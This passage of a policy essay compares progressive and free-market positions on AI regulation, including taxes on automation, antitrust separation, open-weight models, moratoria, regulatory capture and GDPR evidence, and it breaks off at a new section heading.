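The tax proposal has the clearest economic argument. Companies can write off the cost of machines quickly, but they pay payroll tax on every worker. Khanna cites an estimate by the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu that the tax rate is about zero on digital tools and something like 30% on labour. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 before tax and software would do the same job for $55,000. A 30% tax raises the cost of the worker to $65,000, so the company buys the software, even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax. Khanna (2026), in *Rep. Khanna's 14-Point Plan for America*, uses Acemoglu's term "so-so automation" for machines that eliminate jobs without making the country more productive. Taxing AI at least as much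 as workers would discourage this kind of automation. But the tax would also fall on software that makes workers more productive, unless officials can tell the two kinds apart. The seven principles contain no test for that, and they don't specify the size of the data dividend or who would pay it.

By August the workforce agency had become a plan for one million federal jobs. Khanna put the cost at $60 billion a year, which covers only the wages, at $60,000 per job. One million jobs would be enough for less than a third of the 3.5 million truck drivers he wants to protect, so the programme could not absorb a sudden loss of driving jobs, let alone office jobs. When Angelo (2026), in *Ro Khanna blames 'clueless' boomers for Gen Z booing AI*, asked what would happen to graduates whose fields AI threatens, Khanna pointed to cheaper education and the extra healthcare jobs he expects from Medicare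 for All.

Much of the money for Khanna's wider programme would come from a 5% annual tax on billionaires' wealth, which he and Sanders have introduced. He expects it to raise more than $4 trillion over a decade. According to The Spokesman-Review's *In steel country, Silicon Valley's Ro Khanna pitches AI safeguards*, he has already assigned the money to universal childcare, higher pay for teachers and free public college. His statistics on wealth are inconsistent. He told Fox News readers that about 19 billionaires own $3.4 trillion, equal to 12.5% of a year's national output, but told readers of The Nation that they own $3.3 trillion, equal to 10%.

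Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has a narrower plan for the same problem. His bill would tax the industry to create an AI Horizon Fund to pay for job training and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted in his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The money is for workers who lose their jobs to AI or have to change jobs. Khanna increasingly wants to prevent the losses. *America's Next New Deal* (2026), an essay the Sanders Institute published under his name on November 17, calls for "banning AI from replacing workers", including truck drivers and people in hospitality and customer support.

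The same essay proposes letting communities refuse data centres. In April, Khanna had rejected the national moratorium that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed and asked only that data centres meet conditions on power, water and local investment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for 'New Social Contract' for AI* (2026). A local veto stops short of a national halt, but it would have a similar effect if enough communities used it. Khanna said in February that his programme was "not to slow innovation", but by November it included proposals that would slow at least the use of AI in some of the most common jobs in the country.

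### Breaking up the supply chain

Khanna would mostly tax and regulate the big AI companies, while the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, would break some of them up. Its 2025 road map advises campaigners to treat AI as "a fight about power, not progress", which means organising around things people have already experienced, such as a higher electricity bill, a price that an algorithm sets from their personal data, or hospital software that overrules a nurse. The institute complains that the best-known warnings about AI, whether of technical bias or of existential risk, are often remote from people's material lives, and that expertise on AI circulates mostly in "elite and urban corridors". The institute wants far more regulation than Vance does, but it too makes the charge of elitism, and it includes its own field in the criticism.

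AI Now's competition proposals respond to a conflict of interest among cloud providers. Most model developers rent computing from cloud companies, and the largest of these, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also invest in developers or build their own models. A start-up may therefore depend on a provider that competes with it, can learn from its data, and can offer a favoured partner a better price.

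The institute's main remedy is structural separation, a rule that keeps a company at one level of the supply chain out of the others. Cloud companies could not sell foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Companies that make foundation models could not enter other AI markets, chip designers could not invest in AI developers, and Big Tech companies would have to divest their cloud businesses. Congress imposed this kind of separation on railroads in 1906, when it barred them from hauling most goods they had produced themselves, because a railroad that also mined coal could deny freight cars to rival mines.

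Fair-access rules would cover the remaining dealings. Cloud companies would have to offer similar customers the same terms, and could not use what they learn from hosting a customer to build a competing product. Foundation models would have to work on any company's cloud. AI Now also wants regulators to review partnerships between cloud companies and start-ups in advance, including deals below the size at which US merger law requires notice. OpenAI's purchase of Rockset and Nvidia's purchases of Deci AI and OctoAI escaped scrutiny because they were below that size.

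These rules would help a small company that wants cheap, reliable computing. They would do less for one that wants to train a frontier model, because cloud companies and chip makers are among the few investors that can afford to fund the training. Separation could easily leave fewer companies at the frontier and more competition among those that build on their models.

AI Now has its own version of the entrenchment worry. It says audits and risk assessments have often strengthened the industry's leaders, and it prefers outright bans, for example on emotion detection, on setting wages with surveillance data, and on replacing public school teachers with AI. Complying with a ban costs little, but in the same road map AI Now also calls for independent testing throughout the life of an AI system, with no broad exemption for any type of developer. Google can pay for that more easily than a start-up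 can. The institute would point out that foundation-model developers are generally the biggest companies in the market anyway, which is true of most of them.

### Public computing and open models

Competition rules leave the computers under private ownership. Public computing would let universities and small companies train or study models without renting from Amazon or Microsoft. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, with companies contributing some of the computing and models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud. Neither comes close to the size of the frontier developers' own data centres, so for now they are more useful for research than for competing with those developers.

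Some antimonopolists are wary of making access to AI a goal. AI Now advocates public-centred innovation "without AI at the center". People who think AI mostly harms workers also have little reason to want more of it in libraries.

Open-weight models offer another kind of access, because a hospital or newspaper that holds a model's weights can run it on its own machines, keep its data private and adapt the model to its needs. No supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model, and outside researchers can examine it directly. Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware, so public computing and open weights work better together.

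The reply is that releasing a model's weights is permanent. If a company discovers that its closed model helps people break into computers, it can change the model or shut it off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but anyone who has the old one can keep it and retrain it to drop its refusals. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. An op-ed in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes how scientists used generative AI to design complete viral genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. The technique may help treat infections that resist antibiotics. The op-ed warns that a malicious person could misuse a more capable successor, and calls for restricting access to the most dangerous biological capabilities.

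The companies that argue for openness also profit from it. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model loses it few sales and makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge for theirs. Nvidia gains whichever developer wins, and gains again when a law firm stops paying for a closed model and buys its own servers. These interests do not make the argument wrong. Closed developers benefit when a government decides that open models are too dangerous, so self-interest is about as strong a reason to discount OpenAI's case against openness as Meta's case for it.

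### Progressives who want limits

Sanders begins with the same billionaires as Khanna. In a Sanders Institute discussion with Khanna and the writer Naomi Klein, Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein, Bernie Sanders, and Ro Khanna Roundtable Explores Future of AI* quotes him as saying that "the wealthiest people in the world" are pushing the AI revolution. Klein replied that their open aim is to be free of their workers. Khanna compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when he said wages fell for 60 years while Britain grew rich. (Economic historians more often describe stagnation than a fall, but the comparison works either way.)

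At Stanford, Sanders argued for a slowdown, saying that AI and robots might eliminate tens of millions of jobs within a decade, that people were coming to depend on chatbots for emotional support, and that Congress had "not a clue" about the speed of the change. He called the technology "neither good nor bad" and said the question was who would benefit. On this reasoning, a moratorium would give politicians time to write rules that share the gains, which is also Khanna's goal.

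Loss of control has since become a larger part of Sanders's case. On April 29 he brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the Capitol and called for progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence, according to the op-ed in Common Dreams. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November he cited Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. It also reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. By December 3 Sanders was calling AI a national emergency, according to a headline on RealClearPolitics (2026).

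A halt to data centres is poorly targeted for these purposes. It would limit the computing available for future models but leave existing models running, so it would do little to protect a customer-support worker whom a current chatbot could replace. The Common Dreams op-ed addresses some of these problems. Its writer, who has spent a lifetime in peace and anti-racist movements and used to think AI a secondary issue, wants to make "democratic control of AI a central demand" but opposes an indiscriminate halt because it would include hospitals and universities. The proposed moratorium would apply only to new facilities and chips for training the largest frontier models, until developers meet enforceable standards. Training such models would require a licence and an independent safety evaluation, developers would be liable for preventable harm, and development would pause wherever a company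 could not demonstrate safety.

Much of this is the AI safety movement's programme in the language of the left, but the writer differs from the movement on whom to trust. The op-ed argues that progressives should heed the industry's warnings but "reject its claim that only the industry can save ...".

Others on the left opposed AI for reasons other than the risk of extinction. In *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry*, Gyauch-Lewis and Moran (2025) called the hype about AI "largely an elite phenomenon". They cited a Quinnipiac poll in which people in households with more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives by three to one, while those earning less than $50,000 expected more harm by two to one. The poll was about daily life, not catastrophe, so it cannot show who fears extinction, but it does make it hard to describe general unease about AI as a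 concern of the rich.

### Doubts about what AI can do

A large part of the left disagrees with both Khanna and Sanders about the technology itself. Kagan-Kans collected examples from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 of the view that a language model only predicts likely words and understands nothing. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and technology critic, calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traces the view to Emily Bender and "Stochastic Parrots".

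Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word, but Kagan-Kans objects to the claim that this is only what they do. To predict well across billions of cases, a model may have to build some internal representation of the things the words describe. Developers also now train models to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems step by step, which goes beyond copying the statistics of the internet. Kagan-Kans compares people who make the "only" claim to conservatives who used to say that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which is correct but doesn't show how much warming the gas causes.

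He makes the stronger case, and the break-in at Hugging Face has since added support for it. The doubters also need to explain why investors would spend trillions on what they consider autocomplete. According to Kagan-Kans, they usually answer that the public has been fooled.

Doctorow's larger argument, however, is about power and does not depend on the autocomplete comparison. ICWA's *Who serves whom?* quotes him as saying that what matters is "the power relationships of the people who use the device". Ethics Unwrapped lists his 2026 book as *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life after AI*, "reverse centaur" being his term for a person who serves a machine instead of directing it. An employer can use a mediocre chatbot to cut wages, and could do so more easily with a good one.

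In February 2026, Kagan-Kans argued that doubt about AI had kept the left out of the debate. He opened with Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam's view calls for some caution because he works for a company that the left would like to regulate. But the reasoning is sound, since a person who believes that AI does not work has no reason to campaign for a share of its profits or for a treaty to contain it. The charge was less fair by November. The Nation, which Kagan-Kans had cited for comparing AI to a calculator, had printed Khanna's manifesto and then co-published a book whose author takes AI very seriously.

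*Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a September review in the socialist magazine Jacobin, discusses Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*. It quotes his central claim that "a tiny group of people" with enormous resources is trying to "render us obsolete". The reviewer concedes that this sounds tendentious, and adds Lovely's reply that the companies have been candid about wanting to do away with human labour. The reviewer argues that anyone who wants to manage AI's risks will have to confront the industry's concentrated power.

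OR Books' page for *Obsolete* presents "existing harm" and "existential threat" as a false choice. Lovely had argued much the same in his 2024 post *My cover story in Jacobin*, writing that the quarrel over extinction hides a more meaningful divide between people who want AI to be profitable and people who want it to be humane. Concentrated power connects the two dangers because the same few companies decide whom to lay off and how much risk to run. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lovely wrote that he wanted to reach "skeptics and lefties". The forum is where one would expect to find people willing to help sell a book about AI risk, though a hostile reader could call his appeal there proof of who is behind the book.

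### Where access and slowdown conflict

| Position | Diagnosis | Remedy | View of slowdown | View of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna | Billionaires use AI to cut jobs and keep the gains | Taxes, public jobs, bargaining, a safety agency | Against a national data-centre halt; would ban AI from replacing some workers | Absent from his seven principles |
| AI Now Institute | Big Tech controls the supply chain | Separation, fair access, bans on harmful uses | Would stop or slow new data centres until they meet conditions | Wants models to work on any cloud, with no broad exemption for model developers |
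| Open-weight advocates | A few companies sell access on their own terms | Publish the weights | Usually against | For |
| Sanders | Billionaires are pushing a change that may escape control | Data-centre moratorium, superintelligence treaty | For | A treaty would have to cover them |
| Op-ed in Common Dreams | Companies race without public consent | Licences, inspection, liability | For, at the frontier | Would restrict the most dangerous capabilities |
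| Doubters | Sellers exaggerate a weak technology | Puncture the hype, contest its use at work | See no superintelligence to slow down | No shared view |

Taxes, collective bargaining and federal jobs are compatible with a slowdown. Congress could, for example, pass both a billionaire tax and a pause. The pause would probably reduce the tax's revenue, because much of billionaires' wealth is in technology shares, but workers would also need less of that money if AI displaced them more slowly.

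Progressives disagree less about data centres than the word "moratorium" suggests. Khanna would let companies build if they meet conditions, while AI Now would stop or slow building until those conditions are met. The two proposals differ mainly in what happens while officials are still writing the conditions. Sanders's broader halt would also block the data centres needed for public cloud computing, unless the law exempted them.

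Competition policy is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. Fair access is meant to produce more competitors, and ten companies can't agree on a pace as easily as two can. Antitrust law also restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products, which is why Amodei's request that the leading companies coordinate openly drew the accusation of a cartel. A limit that the government sets and enforces on every developer needs no such agreement, so an antimonopolist can consistently support it while opposing a private pact.

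Open weights are the only issue on which access and slowdown clearly conflict. A pause on new training would leave today's open models in use, so the conflict concerns future models capable enough to be dangerous. Governments could permit open release below some level of capability and forbid it above that level, which would preserve most of the cheap, private, adaptable uses that advocates want. The more capable models would then belong to the few companies that can afford to train them, unless the public funded its own model.

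## The argument that slowing AI would entrench the leading companies

Vance, Ng and The Dossier all suspect that restrictions on AI would leave it to the few companies already ahead. Written out in full, their argument has five steps:

1. To slow AI, a government has to make rules, and an agency or court has to enforce them.
2. The leading companies will influence those rules more than anyone else.
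3. The rules will burden smaller rivals more than the leaders.
4. Without the rules, the rivals would have weakened the leaders' position.
5. The loss of competition will do more harm than the slowdown prevents.

Steps 1 to 4 make the case that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies. Rejecting a slowdown for that reason also requires step 5, which critics seldom defend. Step 1 does not always hold, because companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but most proposals involve a government.

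### How industries capture their regulators

The economist George Stigler published the best-known theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*), whereas people had tended to think of it as protecting the public from business. Companies have good reason to seek a government's help because it can do things they can't do themselves, such as forbidding newcomers to enter a market.

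Companies usually spend more than the public to influence regulation. Suppose a licensing rule is worth $100 million to each of three companies and costs each of 300 million Americans one dollar. The companies will pay for lobbyists, but hardly anyone will write to Congress to save a dollar. Dickinson, a law professor, relies on this logic of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs when he predicts that companies like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them.

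Capture can also give companies lax oversight rather than a barrier against new competitors. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. Investigators found that the agency had accepted gifts, and in some cases illegal payments, from the companies it regulated, and that inspection reports were a formality.

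Andreessen's terms "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who added moral campaigners to the theory of regulatory capture in 1983. His example was the bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South, which helped bootleggers by closing legal sellers for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, while the bootleggers supported the politicians more quietly. The two groups did not have to conspire or even meet. R Street, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

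Yandle's theory helps to explain why a law passes and survives, but not whether Sunday drinking is harmful. One way to judge a group's sincerity is to look at the details on which Baptists and bootleggers would disagree, since a sincere Baptist also wants the police to arrest the bootlegger. Safety advocates who want a limit that binds Anthropic and OpenAI pass that test, while a company that wants a limit only for models less carefully tested than its own fails it.

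### Why AI is a likely case

Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, his reasons are the technical complexity of AI, the high stakes, and the concentration of power in a few large firms. He thinks captured safety rules could shut out smaller developers and harm the public, and that existing proposals to prevent capture are inadequate.

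The problem is worse because the company that trains a model is the first, and often the only one, to know what it can do. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel writes that regulators who fall behind can no longer ask the critical questions. Even without bribery, an official who does not understand a test result will probably ask someone who does, and that person is likely to work for the developer or hope to.

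Because the technology changes quickly, the official has to ask again every few months. The same few companies also have the money to fund campaigns and hire the agency's best staff. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examines 100 articles about AI policy and counts 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture.

This makes step 2 of the argument, the leading companies' influence, easy to believe, but how they would use it is less clear. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, lopsided regulation, or weak regulation, which costs a small rival very little.

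### Ball's case against a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) makes the most detailed argument against putting one federal agency in charge of AI. Ball, then a fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, does not oppose oversight. He thinks new and dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in frontier models, so society should build its safeguards there.

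Ball accepts the ordinary theory of regulatory capture, but he notes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He is at least as worried about lobbying by everyone else, including universities, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies. AI might take over some of their work, and an agency with power over every frontier model would give them a single place to lobby. Lawyers might, for example, obtain a rule that a licensed lawyer must check any legal document an AI system drafts. Such a rule would slow the use of AI, entrench lawyers and hurt OpenAI, among others. Ball would leave these conflicts to elected legislators.

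His practical objections are more about the government's limited capacity than about regulatory capture. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and Congress may not fund the work it assigns them. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has old computer systems and too little money, even though both parties support the controls.

Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private bodies would compete, which should hold down the cost of compliance.

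The certifiers might also compete to be lenient. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to rate them well, and Ball's certifiers would have a weaker form of the same incentive. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. This would deter negligence, but only if officials notice it, which would probably happen after a serious accident.

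### Safety as a way to avoid regulation

The comparison with rating agencies comes from Yew and Judge (2025), whose main worry is the opposite of Vance's. Their paper, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examines how AI companies can use safety and privacy techniques to fend off binding laws.

Some techniques for processing data can help companies avoid existing law. In 2018, Google and Mastercard made a deal to compare encrypted records and find out which online advertisements had led to purchases in shops. Google emphasised that neither side could see the other's personally identifiable information. Companies can argue that privacy law does not cover data in this form, even though the deal let Google learn more about how people shop.

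Other techniques help shape future law. Leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards if those capabilities reach a given level. Yew and Judge find a circular argument in how the companies present these tests. The companies describe the tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary promises look sufficient, but they also describe the science of testing as too young for detailed laws. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Amodei called that immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

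Both descriptions can be honest, since a test may be good enough for a cautious company to act on and still too crude to write into a statute. But the companies also fund much of the research that is supposed to mature the science, and they may never accept that it is mature enough. Yew and Judge argue that officials should also ask what the techniques accomplish besides protecting people, though they do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone.

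Companies can use arguments for access, as well as arguments about safety, to escape a rule. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google asked it to exempt open-source software, and the final law includes such an exemption, with some exceptions. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought similar exemptions in SB 1047.

These examples are hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was using fear to bring about regulation, because in them its chief executive was urging legislators to be less strict. A company might want light rules for itself and heavy ones for others, but evidence of that has to come from the terms it asks for.

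### What compliance costs a small company

Step 3 of the argument rests on the fact that some costs of regulation are fixed. A company with a thousand customers needs about as many lawyers to write a safety plan as one with a hundred million.

*Illustration 1: a fixed bill.* Suppose compliance costs every developer $2 million a year. (All the figures are invented.)

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue without an exemption | Share of revenue if companies below $500 million are exempt |
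|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company pays a share of its revenue a thousand times larger than the biggest company does, which could easily turn a profit into a loss. The exemption removes this entire burden for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but a company that grows from $499 million to $500 million gains $1 million in sales and has to pay $2 million.

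Crossing the threshold does not add a very large burden for a company of that size. If it keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the cost of complying takes 4% of that profit. The burden would be much larger if the company also had to wait for official approval before each release, and it might then reasonably prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

State laws already use revenue thresholds, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no revenue would be exempt, whatever it was training. Legislators who fear a catastrophe therefore tend to prefer thresholds based on computing power or capability.

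Ball objects that such thresholds quickly become outdated. He estimates that any given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If that applies to training, a model that costs $1 billion to develop when the law passes could cost $100 million a year later and $10 million the year after that. A law that covers every model with that capability would soon apply to companies that legislators never meant to regulate. Ball also points out that some computing thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to additional training after the main run.

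A law could apply only to large companies working on highly capable models. This would protect small firms, but it would not cover a dangerous model built by a small firm that could afford it. As dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop, legislators have to either place a heavier burden on small firms or leave more dangerous models unregulated.

### Licences and disclosure

How much a slowdown hurts the leading companies' rivals depends mostly on the policy used. Licensing, which requires official permission to train or release a model, is the hardest on newcomers because they must cover legal fees and their running costs while they wait. If a start-up has enough money for one year, a six-month wait uses up half of it, while an established company can keep selling its previous model.

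*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for this kind of approval, argues that the regulator would benefit from how quickly models go out of date. Drug companies behave well toward their regulator because their future profits depend on its approving more drugs. AI developers would have a similar reason, since rivals overtake frontier models every year or so and developers would keep needing approval for new ones. Large training runs are also fairly easy to detect, which makes evasion harder.

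This is a good answer to the fear that companies would ignore the regulator, but a weaker one to the fear of entrenchment, because a company that has taken ten models through the process knows the officials and what they want, while a newcomer does not. The critics' argument applies to licences more than to any other instrument.

The entrenchment argument applies least well to transparency duties, which might require a developer to publish its safety plan and test results and to report accidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish frameworks of this type, so the law would add little to their work, but a newcomer could study their documents and avoid much of the work of developing its own framework. Rivals might even benefit from learning how the leaders test their models.

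Disclosure also does very little to slow AI development. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its safety policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". Publishing such a policy may help outsiders catch a company breaking its word, but people who want time to prepare for superintelligence will need more than disclosure.

### A cap on everyone

A cap on capability forbids all developers from training models beyond a certain level. Whether it protects the leading companies depends on what companies below that level are allowed to do.

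In Illustration 2, a six-month stop, followers such as the developers of open-weight models are four months behind the leaders, and any company allowed to work makes one month of progress each month.

| Rule | Gap at the start | Gap after four months | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders stop, followers may continue to the leaders' level | 4 months | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone stops | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
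| Nobody stops | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |

Under a cap at the leaders' present level (first row), the leaders lose their advantage and customers can choose among several equally capable models. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter proposed roughly this rule. With a four-month gap, its six-month pause would be long enough for others to catch up.

A ban on all further training would preserve the gap between the leading AI companies and their followers. This would help the leaders only if the followers would otherwise have been gaining on them. If the leaders would otherwise have been pulling away, the ban would help the followers.

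The arithmetic leaves out some of the leaders' advantages. They could spend the six months buying chips and improving their methods, then jump ahead as soon as the cap ended. Followers who learn by imitating the newest models might slow down as they approached the cap. A company can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead.

A cap in one country would not bind developers in another. Ball saw no path to global governance of AI in 2025, mainly because of the rivalry between the United States and China. If only American developers stopped, Chinese ones could catch up and then go further. That is a serious objection to a national cap, but it is nearly the opposite of the entrenchment objection, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have little protection from competition if Chinese companies offered equally good models at a lower price.

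### An agreement among the leaders

Amodei's suggestion that the largest developers should be free to coordinate openly raises an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among competitors to hold back better products looks a lot like a promise to limit output, which courts treat severely.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work that endangered the public. The Court refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a rather similar argument.

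Ball says that even sharing safety research carries some legal risk, and he wants a neutral intermediary to handle it. He notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already does this. However, sharing a method for testing models is very different from agreeing on when to release them.

American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore take less legal risk by asking Congress for a cap than by agreeing on one in private, and the public could read the terms. Congress could also permit a narrow agreement on the pace of AI development, with published terms and an expiry date, while forbidding the companies to discuss prices, wages or customers.

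A private agreement to slow down would probably not entrench its members unless they could also restrain other companies, because trailing companies outside the agreement would catch up, as in the first row of the table. The risk of entrenchment is greater if the members control something that outsiders need, as the big cloud companies do. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the agreement and then refused to sell computing power to companies outside it, they could impose the slowdown on their competitors without any law.

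### Whether a race would spread power

Step 4 assumes that competition would weaken the leaders if governments left it alone. Supporters of a slowdown reply that racing also concentrates power. When each new frontier model takes more computing than the last, fewer companies can afford the next one, and those with the richest backers survive. Supporters argue that a cap on computing would at least stop this rise in spending.

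Ball's estimate of falling costs supports the critics on this point. If last year's best model costs a tenth as much this year, smaller companies can offer less advanced models than the leaders and charge less. How much this helps them depends on how much customers value the last few months of progress. A company that uses AI to answer routine emails can probably manage with last year's model, while a bank that needs protection from the newest hacking tools probably needs a newer one.

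The disagreement becomes sharper if AI systems take over AI research. A developer with a four-month lead could then use its better model to build the next one sooner, and the lead would grow. People who expect this have reason to think an unrestricted race ends with one winner, while those who think progress will stay gradual have better reason to trust competition.

Delaying regulation also carries a political risk. If capture depends on money and expertise, an independent agency should be easier to set up before the companies become much richer. Dickinson, by contrast, warns that early laws can lock in early designs, and that changing federal rules has become so burdensome that agencies often leave outdated ones in place. A temporary limit on AI could therefore outlast the danger that justified it. An expiry date would help, though companies that had grown comfortable under the limit would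 lobby to extend it.

Dickinson would mostly rely on general law, such as fraud, contract and injury law. Ball thinks the threat of lawsuits over users' misuse would be especially hard on open-weight developers, because a court could nearly always find that a closed model would have allowed stronger safeguards. Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball says a victim would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue. Declining to pass new laws therefore also favours some competitors over others.

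### Gains and motives

A company can profit from a rule that also benefits the public. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use. In this game, some well-designed rules make the product safer and leave both companies better off. This might happen when each company would like to spend more on safety but fears that the other will not do its share.

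Badly designed minimum standards can have the reverse effect in the same mathematical model. If the law makes demands on the company that adapts the technology, the original developer may spend less on safety and rely on that company to make up the difference, which can leave the product less safe than it would have been without the rule. The original developer is often a very large company and the one adapting its technology a small firm, so such a law could favour the large company and fail to protect the public. A mathematical model cannot show how often this happens, but the possibility is a good reason for legislators to put duties on the developers of base models.

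Safety advocates also reply that a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit. The post *reverse regulatory capture* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, recommends being equally suspicious of companies that lobby for regulation and companies that lobby against it. It adds that politicians can misuse accusations of regulatory capture to protect companies that would prefer no rules.

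This is fair, but motive matters more when outsiders cannot check the facts. If a developer reports that its newest model is too dangerous to release, and nobody else has access to the model, outsiders have reason to discount the report because the developer has an interest in sounding powerful or in restricting its rivals. Letting independent researchers test the model would do more to settle the matter than arguing about the developer's character.

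Critics can also reply that, even if both deserve equal suspicion, a company that captures a regulator is more dangerous than one that defeats a rule, because it has the force of the state behind it while the other still has to compete. That is true for competitors, but it is less reassuring to people whom an unregulated product might harm, or to the families of workers killed in industrial accidents such as the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

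Step 5 requires comparing these harms. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero has reason to reject a slowdown that would cause even slight entrenchment. Someone who accepts the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey should tolerate considerable entrenchment if the slowdown would substantially reduce the risk. Entrenchment, unlike extinction, can be reversible, since governments can sometimes break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in the 1980s. But a company that controlled the only superhuman AI might be much harder to break up, and either a race or a captured regulator could produce such a company.

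## What studies of regulation and industry influence show

Vance told the Paris summit that regulation protects incumbents, and he used the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as his example. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to see and erase it, and requires companies to limit the data they collect. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The law applies to almost anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, so a student who sells a flashlight app has to comply, as Google does.

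Economists have studied the results closely, and much of what they found supports Vance. But some of the damage was temporary, and the effects of a law that covers everyone are a poor basis for predicting the effects of one that covers five companies.

### Websites kept Google and dropped the others

Most websites depend on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site connected to. They compared market concentration, meaning how much of the business goes to the largest vendors, in the weeks before and after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began.

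| Change since before enforcement | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Google and Facebook accounted for the rise in concentration. Websites used fewer vendors and were more likely to keep the large ones, perhaps because these had better products or because site owners trusted large companies to obey the law. A small vendor could comply fully and still lose customers who couldn't easily verify this, which is a separate problem from the fixed cost of lawyers.

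The recovery by December is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so without the GDPR they would probably have ended the year with more than they did. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and some sites may have gone back to their old vendors because others had done so without being punished. Advertising, where the effect lasted, was the category regulators watched most closely. The study covers market shares, not prices, so it cannot show whether websites ended up paying more.

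*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior*, a 2024 study of 6,387 websites, found that weekly visits were down 4.88% three months after the GDPR took effect and 10.02% after eighteen months. The smallest sites and those people visit for pleasure lost the most, but nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors.

The vendor study is somewhat relevant to AI. If a law held hospitals responsible for the AI systems they buy, a cautious hospital might choose OpenAI over an unfamiliar start-up. A law that binds only the largest developers gives the hospital less reason to favor OpenAI, although a developer that had passed an official audit would advertise that.

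### Apps and start-ups that never appeared

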